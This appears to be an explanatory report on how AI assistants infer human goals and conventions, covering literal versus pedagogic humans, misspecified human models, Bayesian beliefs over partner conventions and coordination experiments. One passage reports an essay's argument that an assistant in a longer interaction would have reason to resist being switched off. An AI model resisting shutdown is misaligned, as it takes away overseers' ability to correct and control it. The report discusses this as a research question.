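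Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. The person may have broken that block to teach the assistant, or because it was in the wrong place. Both readings lead to the same conclusion here, but in other situations they lead to different ones.

### Literal and pedagogic people

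*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of people. A *literal human* acts to achieve the goal, without trying to inform the assistant. A *pedagogic human* chooses actions partly to show the assistant what the goal is. A *literal assistant* assumes the person is literal, while a *pragmatic assistant* assumes the person is pedagogic and reads their actions as deliberate signals.

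In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is fine too. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to make the point. If it isn't, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot then gives the grass a probability of

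$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1}=\frac13$$

of being allowed, and a pragmatic robot gives it 0. If the person was literal, the pragmatic robot has become certain on weak evidence. If the person was pedagogic, the literal robot has missed a clear message.

Milli and Dragan prove that these two mistakes are not equally bad. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the literal and the pragmatic assistant, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ the literal and the pedagogic human. In any common-payoff game,

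$$U(A_1,H_1)\;\geq\;U(A_0,H_1)\;\geq\;U(A_0,H_0)\;\geq\;U(A_1,H_0).$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $A_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so $A_0$ can't do better with that person.
2. $H_1$ adapts to the literal assistant, so $H_1$ does at least as well with $A_0$ as $H_0$ does.
3. $A_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so $A_1$ can't do better with that person.

The proof holds even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as a human and a literal assistant do no worse together when the human teaches than when the human doesn't. A literal assistant with a teacher then does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant with someone who isn't teaching.

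But a designer chooses the assistant and not the person, so the ranking alone doesn't settle which assistant to build. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is pedagogic. The pragmatic assistant is the better choice on average only if

$$q\,\big[U(A_1,H_1)-U(A_0,H_1)\big]\;>\;(1-q)\,\big[U(A_0,H_0)-U(A_1,H_0)\big].$$

The ranking guarantees that neither bracket is negative, but their sizes depend on the task. The proof also assumes that a pedagogic human behaves exactly as $H_1$ does, since otherwise $A_1$ is no longer the best response.

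### Sixty people and three colours of tile

People act differently when they are teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) describes an experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each tile colour (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe or lose the player 2 points, which gives eight possible combinations. Every participant knew which colours were safe. Half played just for points. The others also received the points that another person would earn after learning from their moves.

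People who were only playing took efficient routes. The teachers made detours across the safe colours and went back and forth over them. They returned to tiles they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the players. A standard learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task, inferred the tile values more accurately from the teachers' routes. A literal assistant can therefore benefit from teaching without modelling it as teaching, as the second inequality suggests.

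Milli and Dragan used these recordings to test all four pairings. Each assistant watched a route and guessed which of the eight combinations was the true one. The literal assistant with teachers was significantly more accurate than the pragmatic assistant with people who were only playing, as the theory predicts. With teachers, the pragmatic assistant was slightly but not significantly less accurate than the literal assistant, although the theory predicts that it should have done best. The pragmatic assistant was more accurate when simulated teachers followed the teaching model exactly, so the problem was the difference between the model and real teachers.

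Part of the difference was that many people asked to teach didn't follow the teaching model. It was the better fit for just 70.0% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were only playing. In a simulation where people followed the teaching model 70% of the time, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal assistant's hardly changed. Even at 90%, the pragmatic assistant would have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

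The experiment gives no reason to prefer a pragmatic assistant, and only weak evidence that one does harm. It used one kind of puzzle with eight possible answers, and the participants, who thought they were teaching another person, might teach a machine differently.

### Predicting people and inferring their goals

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic assistant by giving it a more accurate model of teachers. Their mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but it did not improve the assistant's guesses about the tiles.

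They use nine invented observations to show how this can happen. The person has goal $\theta_1$ in three of them and $\theta_2$ in the other six, and takes one of three actions each time. The two models agree about $\theta_1$ but not about $\theta_2$.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with $\theta_1$ | 2 times | 1 time | 0 times |
| Both models, $\theta_1$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
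| Observed with $\theta_2$ | 0 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Model 1, $\theta_2$ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, $\theta_2$ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. It gives the nine actions a probability of $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, four times as high as Model 2's $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$.

To compare how well the models infer the goal, suppose that the assistant considers both goals equally likely before it sees an action. Under either model, $x_1$ can only mean $\theta_1$ and $x_3$ can only mean $\theta_2$, so only the three cases of $x_2$ are in doubt. Model 1 gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after $x_2$, so the three correct answers together get $(1/2)^3=0.125$. Model 2 gives $\theta_1$ a probability of 1/3 and $\theta_2$ a probability of 2/3, which yields $(1/3)(2/3)^2\approx0.148$. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but $\theta_2$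 occurs with $x_2$ only twice.) Model 2 is therefore better at inferring the goal, even though it is worse at predicting actions. Model 1 predicts actions better because it predicts $x_3$ better, which doesn't help it infer the goal because $x_3$ already identifies the goal under both models.

The example depends on an error in the assistant's starting belief. The goal is $\theta_2$ in two thirds of the observations, but the assistant starts by giving it a probability of one half, and Model 2's error compensates for this. With the correct starting belief, Model 1 scores 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. No model can do better on average than an exactly right human model combined with the right starting belief. But no real human model is exactly right, and the better predictor of two imperfect models can still be less useful to the assistant. One might predict people's walking speed very well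 and their turns slightly wrong, while the other predicts turns very well and speed slightly wrong. If only the turns depend on the goal, the second is more useful, even if it predicts less of the behaviour overall.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how far such errors can go. When actions can vary continuously, they prove that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a very large error in the inferred goal. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the assistant happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice. They also prove a reassuring result:

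$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2\;\leq\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\sigma(\cdot\mid s,\theta)\,\Vert\,\hat\sigma(\cdot\mid s,\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred goal $\hat\theta$. On the right side, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed policy is from the person's real one. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that if an action becomes less likely as the goal changes in one direction, it does not become more likely again further on.

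Hong and colleagues tested this with recordings of 10 people trying to land a simulated spacecraft. They trained a clone on the recordings and treated it as the true human. The error in the inferred landing site fell as they moved the assumed human from a near-perfect pilot towards the clone. The theorem only limits how large the error can be. A better predictor has a lower limit but may still infer less accurately than a particular worse predictor, so the theorem is compatible with the nine observations.

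Some wrong assumptions do more harm than others. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates people with various biases, such as considering only the next few steps. Wrongly assuming these people were roughly rational harmed the assistant's inferences far more than the biases did when the assistant knew about them. If a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they haven't considered a larger one further away, an assistant that assumes rationality concludes that the two are worth nearly the same to them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) suggests that designers might deliberately err towards the less harmful assumptions. Milli and Dragan's case for the literal assistant follows the same logic.

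### A user who can't get the shape they want

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal assistant has a different fault, which is that it can leave the person with no way to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. The goal is one of two shapes, called wide and tall in this report. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect block loses one.

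Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the wide shape. A literal human who wants it always starts at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start in either place, so they start at the side half the time. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

$$\frac{b\times1}{b\times1+(1-b)\times\tfrac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.2, the belief rises only to 1/3. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot is certain they want the tall shape and adds a block at the side. The person therefore gets the tall shape either way whenever $b$ is below 1/3. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational one.

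The remedy of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response*, works as follows:

1. For each goal, compute what a literal human would do.
2. For each human action, compute what a literal robot would conclude and how it would respond, with some randomness in its response.
3. For each goal, find the human actions that work best with this robot.
4. Check that no action is best for two goals, and that the pair can still achieve the best possible result after each of these actions. If either check fails, the method gives no solution.
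5. Have the real robot treat each of these actions as a signal for its goal.

The randomness in step 2 breaks the tie between the two ways of starting the tall shape, so each goal now has its own best first move. With $b$ at 0.2 and the amount of randomness that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use in their figures, the literal robot follows a side block with another side block about 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block about 12% of the time. A person who wants the tall shape therefore earns 1.76 on average by starting on top and 1.32 by starting at the side. A person who wants the wide shape earns 0.68 by starting at the side and −0.24 by starting on top. A pragmatic robot that assumes a fully rational pedagogic human therefore assigns probability 1 to the wide shape when it sees a block at the side, however low the probability was before.

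Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in *action-separable* games, which are the games that pass both checks in step 4. These games must have at least as many human actions as goals, because each goal needs its own signal. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and more than $10^{400}$ plans, so it falls far short of this requirement. A person could signal a plan there over many moves, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such cases to future work.

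### When the person isn't signalling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address Milli and Dragan's objection by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what the person does, and so gives them more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. This is partly right in the block example. A person can get the pragmatic robot to build the wide shape by starting at the side and the tall shape by starting on top, while no first move leads to the wide shape with the literal robot.

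But the person has to know which first move means what. A literal human who wants the tall shape may start at the side, which is a perfectly good move, and the pragmatic robot then spoils the shape by adding a second block there. The reward values in the example imply these average rewards when $b$ is 0.2 and really is how often people want the wide shape:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
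| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

These numbers match Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 with a pedagogic human and loses 0.4 with a literal one, so it is better only if more than half of users are signalling. For any $b$ below 1/3, the required share is $(1-3b)/(1-b)$. If one person in twenty wants the wide shape ($b = 0.05$), it rises to about 89%. The literal robot serves people with unusual goals worst, but the more unusual the goal, the surer a designer has to be that users know the code before switching to the pragmatic robot.

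The 2026 experiments don't test this risk. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated what each robot would believe after a block at the side, for a range of initial beliefs and degrees of human rationality. They had the literal robot assume a literal human and the pragmatic robot assume a pedagogic one. They never paired the pragmatic robot with a literal human, and no real people took part. Their reply shows that a literal assistant can be impossible to correct in a single step, which an average score can hide, but it doesn't answer the objection that people may not be signalling.

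A person could learn the code, perhaps after one spoiled shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that the code is natural to guess, because a literal human already starts at the side more often when they want the wide shape. More complicated tasks may have several equally good codes. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), an earlier paper, notes that two actions with two corresponding interpretations can lead to different equilibria. The meaning of a signal is then a convention, and the assistant can't assume that its user has picked the same one.

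An assistant that accepts correction in a one-step interaction may still resist it in a longer one. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online essay whose title uses an older name for assistance games, examines when an assistant would let a person switch it off. An assistant switched off in a one-round game loses no future opportunities, but in a longer game it would lose the chance to keep learning and helping, which gives it a reason to resist.

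### Telling the two kinds of people apart

An assistant might work out which kind of person it is dealing with instead of making one assumption about everybody. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this when following building instructions. Two simulated speakers sometimes left out the colour or the number of blocks. Pragmatic Pia did so only when the missing detail matched the previous structure, while Literal Lisa often left out details that didn't match. Neither speaker was teaching, but the builder faced a similar choice between relying only on what the speaker had said and assuming that an omission meant something.

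A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each clarifying question deducted 5. A builder that asked one question and then built correctly scored 5 points. Guessing had a higher expected score only if the guess had more than a 75% chance of being right. The usual guess was always right for Pia but was right for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. A builder that had learned this difference would ask Pia nothing and ask Lisa about nearly every incomplete instruction.

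None of the three models did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia 11.75 questions on average and Lisa 12, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked them 8.5 and 9.5. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions and got 73.1% of the structures right, compared with 85.6% for Gemini and 89.4% for Claude. In a separate test without questions, however, GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported lower confidence with Lisa's incomplete instructions than with Pia's. They detected the difference between the speakers but didn't use it to decide when to ask. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

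People adjusted more, though under different conditions. The 40 human builders who typed at least one question did so for 37.1% of instructions with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though nobody answered their questions.

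## How can an assistant stay uncertain about which convention the human is using?

An assistant can start out unsure about the human's convention and settle on one gradually, as a good builder would have done with each speaker in the game with Pia and Lisa. Its designer lists several policies that the human might be following, and the assistant gives each one a probability, which it updates after each of the human's actions. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, trace this idea to game theory of the 1960s and analyse when it works. An expert can write the list of policies by hand, or a program can extract it from recordings.

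Let $b(k)$ be the probability that the human follows convention $k$, and let $\sigma_k(a\mid s)$ be the probability that someone following it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After the human takes action $a$, the new belief is

$$b'(k)=\frac{b(k)\,\sigma_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_j b(j)\,\sigma_j(a\mid s)}.$$

In an assistance game, the assistant updates its belief about the human's goal in the same way, but treats the human's policy for each goal as known. Here the policy itself is in doubt. To choose its own action $x$, the assistant works out $Q_k(s,x)$, the value of $x$ if the human follows convention $k$, and picks the action with the best average over its belief:

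$$x^*=\arg\max_x\sum_k b(k)\,Q_k(s,x).$$

### The table and the chairs again

In the example of the robot and the person clearing a room, going to the heavy table scores 8 if the person takes the other end and 1 if not, while carrying chairs scores 4 either way. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the convention it expects, "table first", 0.3 to "chairs first" and 0.1 to some unknown convention. It cautiously assumes that a person with an unknown convention won't come to the table. The table plan is then worth $0.6\times8+0.4\times1=5.2$ on average, so the robot prefers it to the chairs.

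Before the robot moves, the person picks up a chair. Someone who follows "table first" might do this occasionally, to clear a path.

| Convention | Belief before | Probability of picking up a chair | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table first | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Chairs first | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The table plan is now worth only about 1.6, so the robot carries chairs. A robot whose only partner model was "table first" would still have expected 8 from the table plan.

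Averaging over the conventions can lead to a different choice than acting on the most likely one. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, "table first" would still be the most likely convention, but the table plan would be worth 3.8, slightly less than the chairs.

The average can also favour an action that isn't the best response to any convention. Suppose a robot meets someone in a corridor and gets 10 if both keep to the same side, 0 if they collide and 6 if it stands still and lets the person find a way round. If it thinks left and right are equally likely, choosing either side is worth 5, so it stands still. That is reasonable once, but if the person stops as well, the robot learns nothing and the same calculation keeps it standing there. A robot that averaged the actions instead of their values would do worse, because the average of left and right is straight ahead, towards the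 person.

If the robot plans several steps ahead but keeps its belief fixed throughout the simulated future, it makes a related mistake and treats a person who always keeps left as someone who tosses a coin at every step. The planner that Albrecht and colleagues study avoids this by updating its belief inside each simulated future, so it can also account for what an action would reveal about the person. However, its computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

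### What it is worth to know first

If the robot could learn the person's convention before choosing, it would go to the table in the 60% of cases where the person follows "table first" and carry chairs in the rest. It would then earn $0.6\times8+0.4\times4=6.4$ points on average, instead of 5.2. Learning the convention at the start therefore adds at most 1.2 points on average, so a question isn't worth asking if the delay or annoyance it causes would lose more than that.

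Watching the person's first move gives the robot part of this benefit. With probability 0.35 the person picks up a chair, and the robot then earns 4. Otherwise its belief in "table first" rises to about 0.88, and the table plan is worth about 7.14. The average is

$$0.35\times4+0.65\times7.14\approx6.04,$$

so watching is worth about 0.84. Asking is the better choice only if it costs at most 0.36 more than watching, assuming that the person answers truthfully and then acts on the answer.

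Knowing what the person will do is worth more when the robot is closer to switching actions. If $p$ is the probability that the person will come to the table, full knowledge is worth $3(1-p)$ when $p$ is above $3/7$ and $4p$ when it is below. This value peaks at about 1.7 at the threshold and falls to 0.15 when $p$ is 0.95. Once the person has picked up a chair, asking the same question is worth only about 0.34. An assistant that asks whenever it is uncertain will therefore ask many questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does.

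The robot could also probe, for instance by stepping towards the table to see whether the person follows. Besides taking time, a probe can do harm, because the partner reacts to it. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner who plays C after the other player has played C. If the other player plays D, the partner switches to D forever with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent can learn about this probability only by playing D, but that may trigger the permanent switch, and the agent still won't be certain which probability is right.

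Evidence can also arrive too late to undo the effects of the first moves. Albrecht and colleagues ran their planner in 78 small two-player games. It started with ten possible partner policies, including the true one. It often identified the right policy after three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20. But its starting belief could affect its long-run average reward. Different starting beliefs led to different first moves, and the other player adapted to those moves, so the games developed differently. Planning further ahead reduced this effect in some games and increased it in others. All the partners were programs, but people also react to an assistant's first moves.

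### Beliefs about who does which task

*Bayesian Delegation* applies the method to the division of work in a kitchen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, give each agent a belief over every way of assigning the current tasks. If two cooks face a tomato and a lettuce to chop, there are four possibilities: each cook takes one vegetable, in either of two ways, or both work on the same one. The probability of the agents' actions under an assignment is proportional to

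$$\prod_i\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{T_i}(s,a_i)\big),$$

where $T_i$ is the task that the assignment gives to agent $i$, and $Q_{T_i}$ measures how well action $a_i$ advances it. A large $\beta$ means that the agent expects nearly perfect movement, and a $\beta$ of 0 means that it expects random movement. A cook who walks towards the lettuce thus makes the assignments in which that cook chops lettuce more likely.

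The starting belief favours tasks that the agents can finish quickly. At each step, the agent acts on the most likely assignment rather than on an average. If that assignment gives both agents the same task, the agent computes a joint plan and carries out its own part.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with three recipes in each of three kitchens and counted the steps until the meal was ready, up to a limit of 100. They compared it with four variants. One starts with all assignments equally likely, one never updates its belief, one never lets two agents share a task, and one ignores the partner's choice of task.

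| Agent | Steps with its own kind | Steps with the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Equal starting belief | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Belief never updated | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| No shared tasks | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| Partner ignored | 71.1 | 63.4 |

Updating the belief saved only about two steps on average. When agents were paired with others of the same type, the agent that started with a sensible belief and never revised it did much better than the agent that started with a uniform belief and updated it. Much of the benefit therefore came from a good first guess about how to divide the work and from the ability to share a task.

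Updating mattered more when a recipe allowed several orders. To make a salad, cooks can combine the chopped tomato and lettuce and then plate them, or plate either vegetable first. When a counter separates the cooks, neither can make the salad alone, so they have to settle on the same order. Agents that didn't learn from their partner often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down.

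Wang and colleagues showed 45 people scenes of two agents at work and asked what each agent was doing. The participants' answers matched the beliefs computed by Bayesian Delegation better than those computed by the four variants. This suggests that the method's inferences about actions are somewhat like people's. No people cooked with these agents, though, so the results don't show whether people would find Bayesian Delegation a good partner.

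The number of possible explanations can grow without limit when agents reason about each other's reasoning. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) studies groups of three hunters in which an observer has to infer who is cooperating with whom. One hunter may be responding to two others who are cooperating, and those two may be responding to a simpler version of the first. Shum and colleagues limit the depth of this reasoning because the inference would otherwise be impossible. Any practical list of conventions needs a similar limit.

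### When the belief is right and the action is wrong

An assistant can correctly infer what its partner is doing and still keep following a plan that no longer fits. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to language models that cook with a partner. A language model chooses the agent's next task, such as washing plates, and a separate program carries it out. The partner may switch to the same task before the agent finishes it.

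Their system, BayesBeliefAgent, updates a belief over the partner's current task without using the language model. It also uses surprise as a reason to stop and reconsider:

1. The agent takes the task that it currently considers most likely for the partner.
2. It calculates how probable the partner's latest actions would be if the partner were doing this task.
3. If the probability is below a threshold, and the agent has held this estimate firmly for a while, it interrupts its own task.
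4. It updates the belief and asks the language model for a new task.

The agent must check whether an action is surprising before it updates its belief, because the action no longer looks surprising once the belief has shifted to a task that explains it. The conditions on the estimate keep the agent from replanning while its belief is still unsettled.

Goel and colleagues compared this system with ProAgent, another language-model planner, which doesn't revise its beliefs in this way. The partners were twelve programs that preferred different kitchen jobs. The table shows the share of estimates of the partner's task that were correct. It also shows the *belief-action gap*, the share of decisions in which the agent had the right estimate but chose or continued a task that didn't complement the partner's.

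| Kitchen | Correct estimates: BayesBeliefAgent | Correct estimates: ProAgent | Gap: BayesBeliefAgent | Gap: ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 79% | 78% | 20% | 41% |
| Ring | 71% | 71% | 28% | 38% |
| Forced Coordination | 61% | 60% | 42% | 47% |

The two agents estimated the partner's task equally well, so better estimates can't explain the smaller gap. Gemini and GPT-5.1 showed a similar weakness with Pia and Lisa.

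Replanning more often can also raise the score, but with many more interruptions. With partners who preferred plating and washing in the open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent earned 1,533 points and interrupted itself twice per game. An agent that replanned every ten steps earned 1,490 with 43 interruptions, and one that consulted a second language model earned 1,480 with 119. Scores varied so much from game to game that these differences in score mean little.

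BayesBeliefAgent's good belief about its partner didn't make up for its weak planner. In Ring and Forced Coordination, GAMMA, which learns from a wide range of generated partners, scored higher with every group of partners. BayesBeliefAgent also can't see how its partner carries out a task, so it relies on the unverified assumption that the partner moves as the agent's own control program would. A person who washes plates slowly or in an odd order may therefore look like someone doing a different job. Goel and colleagues didn't test the system with people.

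### Words that mean different things to different partners

In *Codenames*, only the clue-giver knows which of 25 words belong to the team. The clue-giver offers a one-word clue and a number, and the guesser picks the words that seem to fit. If the guesser picks the "assassin" word, the team loses at once. *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (Bills, Blaylock and Archibald, 2024) presents agents for both roles that estimate how likely each possible vocabulary is to be their partner's. Each vocabulary is a *word embedding*, which represents words as points in a space, with related words close together. The word closest to a clue may differ between embeddings trained on different texts.

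The design can also represent how deeply the partner reasons. A simple guesser picks the nearest words, while a more sophisticated one asks why the clue-giver chose this clue and not another. Bills and colleagues tested only the first level of this hierarchy, and the partners in the table below differed in vocabulary. Each agent had a list of four embeddings and played 500 games with each of eight partners, four of which used embeddings not on the list. Some agents also allowed for random variation, or *noise*, in how a partner understands a word. The table shows the share of games won, and for the guesser it shows the best variant without noise.

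| Agent | Partners on the list | Partners not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Clue-giver, best single model | 92.6% | 71.8% |
| Clue-giver with a belief | 96.0% | 76.1% |
| Clue-giver with a belief, allowing for noise | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Guesser, best single model | 92.6% | 70.6% |
| Guesser with a belief | 97.5% | 53.4% |
| Guesser with a belief, allowing for noise | 96.2% | 52.2% |

A clue-giver that allows for noise avoids clues that work only if the partner understands them in exactly one way. Allowing for noise lowered the clue-giver's share of wins by 10 percentage points with familiar partners and raised it by 11 with unfamiliar ones. Whether this caution helps overall therefore depends on how often the partner is one the designer didn't foresee.

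The guesser did much worse than the best single model when the partner wasn't on its list. Bills and colleagues suggest that it learns more slowly than the clue-giver because it can't tell whether a surprising clue reflects an unusual vocabulary or an unusual set of words on the team's side. The clue-giver can see all the cards, so a surprising guess reveals something about the guesser's vocabulary.

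Like the guesser, a Hanabi player who receives a red hint is unsure both about the card and about what this partner means by red. In *Overcooked*, everything is visible, so the partner's movements are evidence only about the partner. A belief over conventions should therefore be easier to learn there than in a game with hidden cards. The *Codenames* partners were all programs, and a person's sense of how words relate may not resemble any of the eight embeddings.

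### What carries over to the next partner

An assistant that has worked with many people has to decide how much of what it learned from them applies to a new user. If it pools everything, it treats the new user as an average of the earlier ones. If it keeps each person's data separate, it starts from nothing every time. Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations*, describe a compromise with two levels of belief:

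$$P(\phi_k,\Theta\mid D_k)\;\propto\;P(D_k\mid\phi_k)\,P(\phi_k\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta).$$

$\phi_k$ stands for what words mean to partner $k$, $D_k$ for the exchanges with that partner so far, and $\Theta$ for what words tend to mean in the community. The middle term keeps the estimate of a partner's meanings close to the community's until the evidence indicates otherwise.

In a simulation, a listener chose between two objects, and every speaker used the same word for the same object. The listener began at 50% accuracy with the first speaker and quickly improved. With the second speaker, its accuracy fell back almost to 50%, because the first speaker's usage might have been a personal habit. With the fourth speaker, it began at about 75%, because the earlier speakers had all used the word the same way.

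Hawkins and colleagues tested these predictions with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played a picture-describing game for 16 rounds with each of the other three members in turn. Descriptions got shorter over the rounds with each partner and longer again when the partner changed, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first for the previous partner. Listeners' accuracy improved and fell back in the same pattern, and people increasingly used the same words as the group members they weren't currently playing with. Neither full pooling nor full separation fits these results, because full pooling predicts no return to longer descriptions and full separation predicts no improvement from one partner to the next.

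The later version of the model, in *From partners to populations*, also specifies how to act on such a belief. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says "sclerotic aorta" to a patient. Other doctors know the term, but a new patient may not. A speaker who averages over the possibilities that the listener does and doesn't know the term will choose a longer phrase with the patient and the short term with another doctor. An assistant would need some idea of which community its user belongs to, because a starting belief learned from doctors would suit patients badly.

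Shih and colleagues approach the same problem without an explicit belief. They object that modelling everything about a partner soon becomes too much to compute, and train a network with separate parts for the task and for each partner. When the agent plays with partner $i$, it chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\;\propto\;g^{\text{task}}(a\mid s)\;g_i^{\text{partner}}(a\mid z),$$

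where $z$ is a summary of the situation that the task part passes on. Training pushes the task part towards the average of the best responses to all the training partners. In the lever game, if only one lever carries a prize, the task part puts all its probability there and the partner part can't change the choice. If two levers carry equal prizes, the task part might give each 0.5, and a partner part that gives 0.9 and 0.1 then settles the matter. With a new partner, the agent keeps the task part and starts the partner part afresh, so it doesn't have to learn again which levers are worthless.

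Shih and colleagues first checked that people's conventions persist when the task changes. They had 23 pairs of people play the lever game without talking, then gave them a new set of situations. On the first try, pairs coordinated much better when the two good levers were the same as before than when they were different. In tests with artificial partners on the lever game, a block-placing task and a one-colour version of Hanabi, the divided network generally adapted to new partners faster than networks that lacked the division or didn't train the task part in this way. In one test, the partners copied choices that people had made in the study.

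One model of partners assumes that a person's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choice in another. An assistant can learn much faster if it instead assigns probabilities to whole conventions. In Hanabi, for example, after one colour hint that clearly means "play this", the assistant can expect the person to use number hints in the way that usually goes with that use of colour hints. But it can only do this for conventions that someone has listed in advance.

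### When the person's convention isn't on the list

Two robot methods build the list by computing equilibria of the task. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a robot picks up and places objects close to a person doing the same. The task has several equilibria, depending on who gives way. The robot infers which one the person is following, assuming that social norms and personality influence the choice. With a simulated human who could be defensive, selfish or norm-following, the robot had less than half as many collisions as the best alternative and finished sooner. In a study with real participants, it performed about as well as a human partner.

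*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020) describes a similar method for continuous movement, where there may be too many equilibria to list. The method runs a solver from many random starting points and keeps the equilibria it reaches. If no starting point leads to the equilibrium the people are following, the robot can't infer it, however long it observes them.

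An assistant in this position doesn't necessarily become less certain. Suppose that the person clearing the room fetches a vacuum cleaner. The robot considers this very unlikely under "table first" (0.01) and even less likely under "chairs first" (0.001). With only these two conventions on the list, and the first twice as likely as the second to begin with, its belief in "table first" rises to

$$\frac{0.6\times0.01}{0.6\times0.01+0.3\times0.001}\approx0.95.$$

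The robot goes to the table with great confidence because "table first" explains the human's behavior better than the other convention, though both explain it poorly. If the list also includes the unknown convention, with a starting probability of 0.1 and a 0.1 chance of fetching the vacuum cleaner, the belief in "table first" is only about 0.37 and the robot carries chairs. Including the unknown convention helps protect the robot from overconfidence, but the designer has to make up both of its probabilities.

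Albrecht and colleagues emphasise that such beliefs show only how plausible each hypothesis is relative to the others, not whether any of them is true. They prove that the predictions eventually become accurate if the partner keeps to one policy and that policy is on the list with a starting probability above 0. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) shows that this formal guarantee can fail even for a partner who chooses between two actions with a fixed probability. If the agent spreads its belief smoothly over all possible values of that probability, the true value gets probability 0. This matters little in practice, since values very close to the true one give almost equally good predictions.

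A wrong list of hypotheses isn't always harmful. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a partner alternates between left and right, and the agent has to match the partner's action once. An agent with two wrong hypotheses still succeeds within two rounds. But an agent whose only hypothesis is that the partner alternates in the opposite order chooses the wrong side every time and never completes the task.

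They therefore propose a separate test of the hypothesis itself. The program generates the actions the hypothesis would have produced in the same situations and calculates how unusual the partner's real actions are by comparison. If they are too unusual, the program rejects the hypothesis and can switch to a cautious default. For the robot clearing the room, the default would be carrying chairs.

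A robot can also adjust how much it relies on its model of the human. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot infer $\beta$, which Bayesian Delegation fixes in advance. Suppose the model rates one of two actions 1 point higher than the other, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to $\beta=3$ and 0.1 to $\beta=0$. The person should choose the lower-rated action about 5% of the time if $\beta=3$, and half the time if $\beta=0$, which would make the model useless. If the person chooses that action once, the probability that $\beta=0$ rises from 0.1 to 0.54, and after a second time it reaches 0.93. The robot's predictions then spread over many possible movements, so it keeps a greater distance from the person. It can do this without knowing what the person is really doing, but it doesn't learn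 how to help.

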